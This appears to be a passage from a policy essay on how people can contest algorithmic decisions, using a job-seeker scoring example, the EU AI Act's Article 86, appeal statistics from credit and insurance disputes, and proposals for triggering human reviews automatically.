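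European regulators say that a token gesture by a human doesn't count as human involvement, but a job seeker can hardly prove that her adviser's review was a token. The rate at which advisers override the score is only a rough guide to this, because they may agree with it for good reasons. An agency could test the reviews by hiding the score from advisers in a random tenth of cases. If advisers refused coaching to people like the nurse much more often when they could see the 41%, the score would be determining the outcome. Only the agency can run that test, and it has a legal incentive not to. Ferrari Zumbini and Monaco add that staff may also feel pressure to follow a recommendation, because an official who departs from it might be liable if it turns out to have been better.

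The court's position has some merit, though. An adviser who actually makes the decision can handle the case in the second row of the table, which no formal right covers. If the nurse tells him about her father, he can sign her up for coaching the same afternoon.

The EU's AI Act partly closes the gap. Article 86, quoted in Springlex's *Article 86 Right to explanation of individual decision-making* (2024), covers decisions taken "on the basis of" a high-risk system's output, so it applies even when a human is involved. A person who believes such a decision has harmed their health, safety or fundamental rights can require whoever used the system to explain its role and the main elements of the decision. Article 86 doesn't give them a right to a new decision, and the agency or employer that owes the explanation may know little about how its vendor chose the model.

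The start date of the right in Article 86 is unclear. It was due to apply from 2 August 2026, and the amendment that the European Union passed that July didn't change this. The law firm Steptoe notes in *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force* that obligations the amendment doesn't address keep their dates. But the rules that define high-risk systems are among those postponed to December 2027, so the right probably has nothing to apply to until then. The longer grace periods for systems already in use could delay it further.

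### Do explanations and appeals help people win?

Researchers have mostly asked whether explanations and appeals make a decision seem fair. Yurrita and colleagues (2023), in *Disentangling Fairness Perceptions in Algorithmic Decision-Making*, gave 267 people fictional loan decisions. Explanations made participants feel better informed, and a chance to contest the decision made the procedure seem fairer, but the researchers found no evidence that human oversight had any effect. Lyons and colleagues (2022), in *What's the Appeal?*, found that people preferred appeals that were reviewed by a human, let them take part, and finished quickly. These findings don't show whether an appeal would change anyone's result.

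The best evidence on contesting a score comes from older appeal channels outside AI. In 2012 the US Federal Trade Commission reported on 1,001 consumers who had checked their credit reports with a trained helper. About 26% found and disputed an error that might matter, 21% got at least one report corrected, and 13% saw a credit score change. About 5% saw a change large enough to move them into a better risk band. So a right to see and correct inputs works, at least with a helper. Few people have that help, and the right doesn't let people contest the scoring formula. The applicants suing Eightfold want a similar channel for its match scores.

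Many people who could appeal a health insurer's decision don't. According to KFF, a health-policy research group, Medicare Advantage plans, the private insurance that many older Americans choose, turned down about 3.2 million requests to approve treatment in 2023. Software didn't make all these decisions. Patients or their doctors appealed 11.7% of the refusals, and 81.7% of the appeals succeeded at least in part. The people who appealed probably had stronger cases than those who didn't, so we can't conclude that four-fifths of all the refusals were wrong. But the other 88% probably included some mistakes too, and nobody reviewed them.

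### Designing a right to contest

The law professors Margot Kaminski and Jennifer Urban argued in *The Right to Contest AI* (2021) that the United States should create an individual right to challenge AI decisions, modelled on due process, in addition to audits and other checks on whole systems. They classify existing dispute procedures by whether they follow detailed rules or loose standards, and by whether they also give the person a substantive right that the procedure enforces.

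The United States has detailed, substantive rules for credit-card disputes. If a customer writes within 60 days of a wrong bill, the bank must acknowledge the letter within 30 days and answer it within two billing cycles. The bank can't try to collect the disputed amount in the meantime, and if a thief used the card, the customer owes at most $50. Article 22 is much vaguer. It lets a person "contest" an automated decision but sets no deadline and doesn't specify what would make the decision wrong. If the nurse told a reviewer that the model ignores her father, the reviewer could reject the challenge by correctly replying that it ignores everybody's father.

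Detailed rules for contesting a decision aren't enough if people don't use them. Under American copyright law, a person whose video a website takes down can file a counter-notice, and the website must normally restore the video unless the complainant sues. In a 2016 study, Urban and two colleagues examined a sample of more than 100 million takedown requests and found that nearly 30% were of questionable validity, yet counter-notices were rare. Employment agencies will probably see few appeals too, since someone who has just lost a job has more urgent things to do than contest a cutoff score. That is a reason to start some reviews automatically.

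Disagreement between equally good models could trigger a review by a person. Marx and colleagues, who devised the measure of ambiguity, pointed out that the people it counts could contest their predictions, because those predictions depended on which model was chosen. The nurse's agency could keep its seven qualifying models running and send anyone they disagree about to an adviser before refusing coaching. She wouldn't have to know there were seven models or argue about them. This is about the only proposal that addresses the third row of the table.

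This trigger could require an enormous number of reviews, as the results for American defendants and Catalan prisoners suggest. The agency could reduce that number by trying fewer models when it looks for rivals, but that would let it control who gets a review. A simpler trigger, a score within five points of the threshold, would also give the nurse a review and is harder to manipulate. Neither trigger identifies people whom all the models get wrong for the same reason.

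Coaching places are also limited. If the nurse wins her review and takes the last place, someone else loses it without a hearing. The agency could hold back some places for reviews, perhaps ten in a hundred, but that would slightly lower the threshold for everyone else. Appeals about loans or parole decisions don't usually have this problem.

A hearing about one person seems the wrong place to contest the target, the threshold or the list of features, because changing any of them affects everybody. Lazar's account suits these choices better. He thinks that when computer systems are used to govern, officials owe explanations to the political community as well as to the person concerned, so that its members can judge whether they are being governed legitimately. In Austria, a regulator acting for job seekers in general stopped the score. An adviser can make an exception for one nurse who mentions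 her father, but a union or a carers' association could press the agency to start recording unpaid care for everyone who registers.
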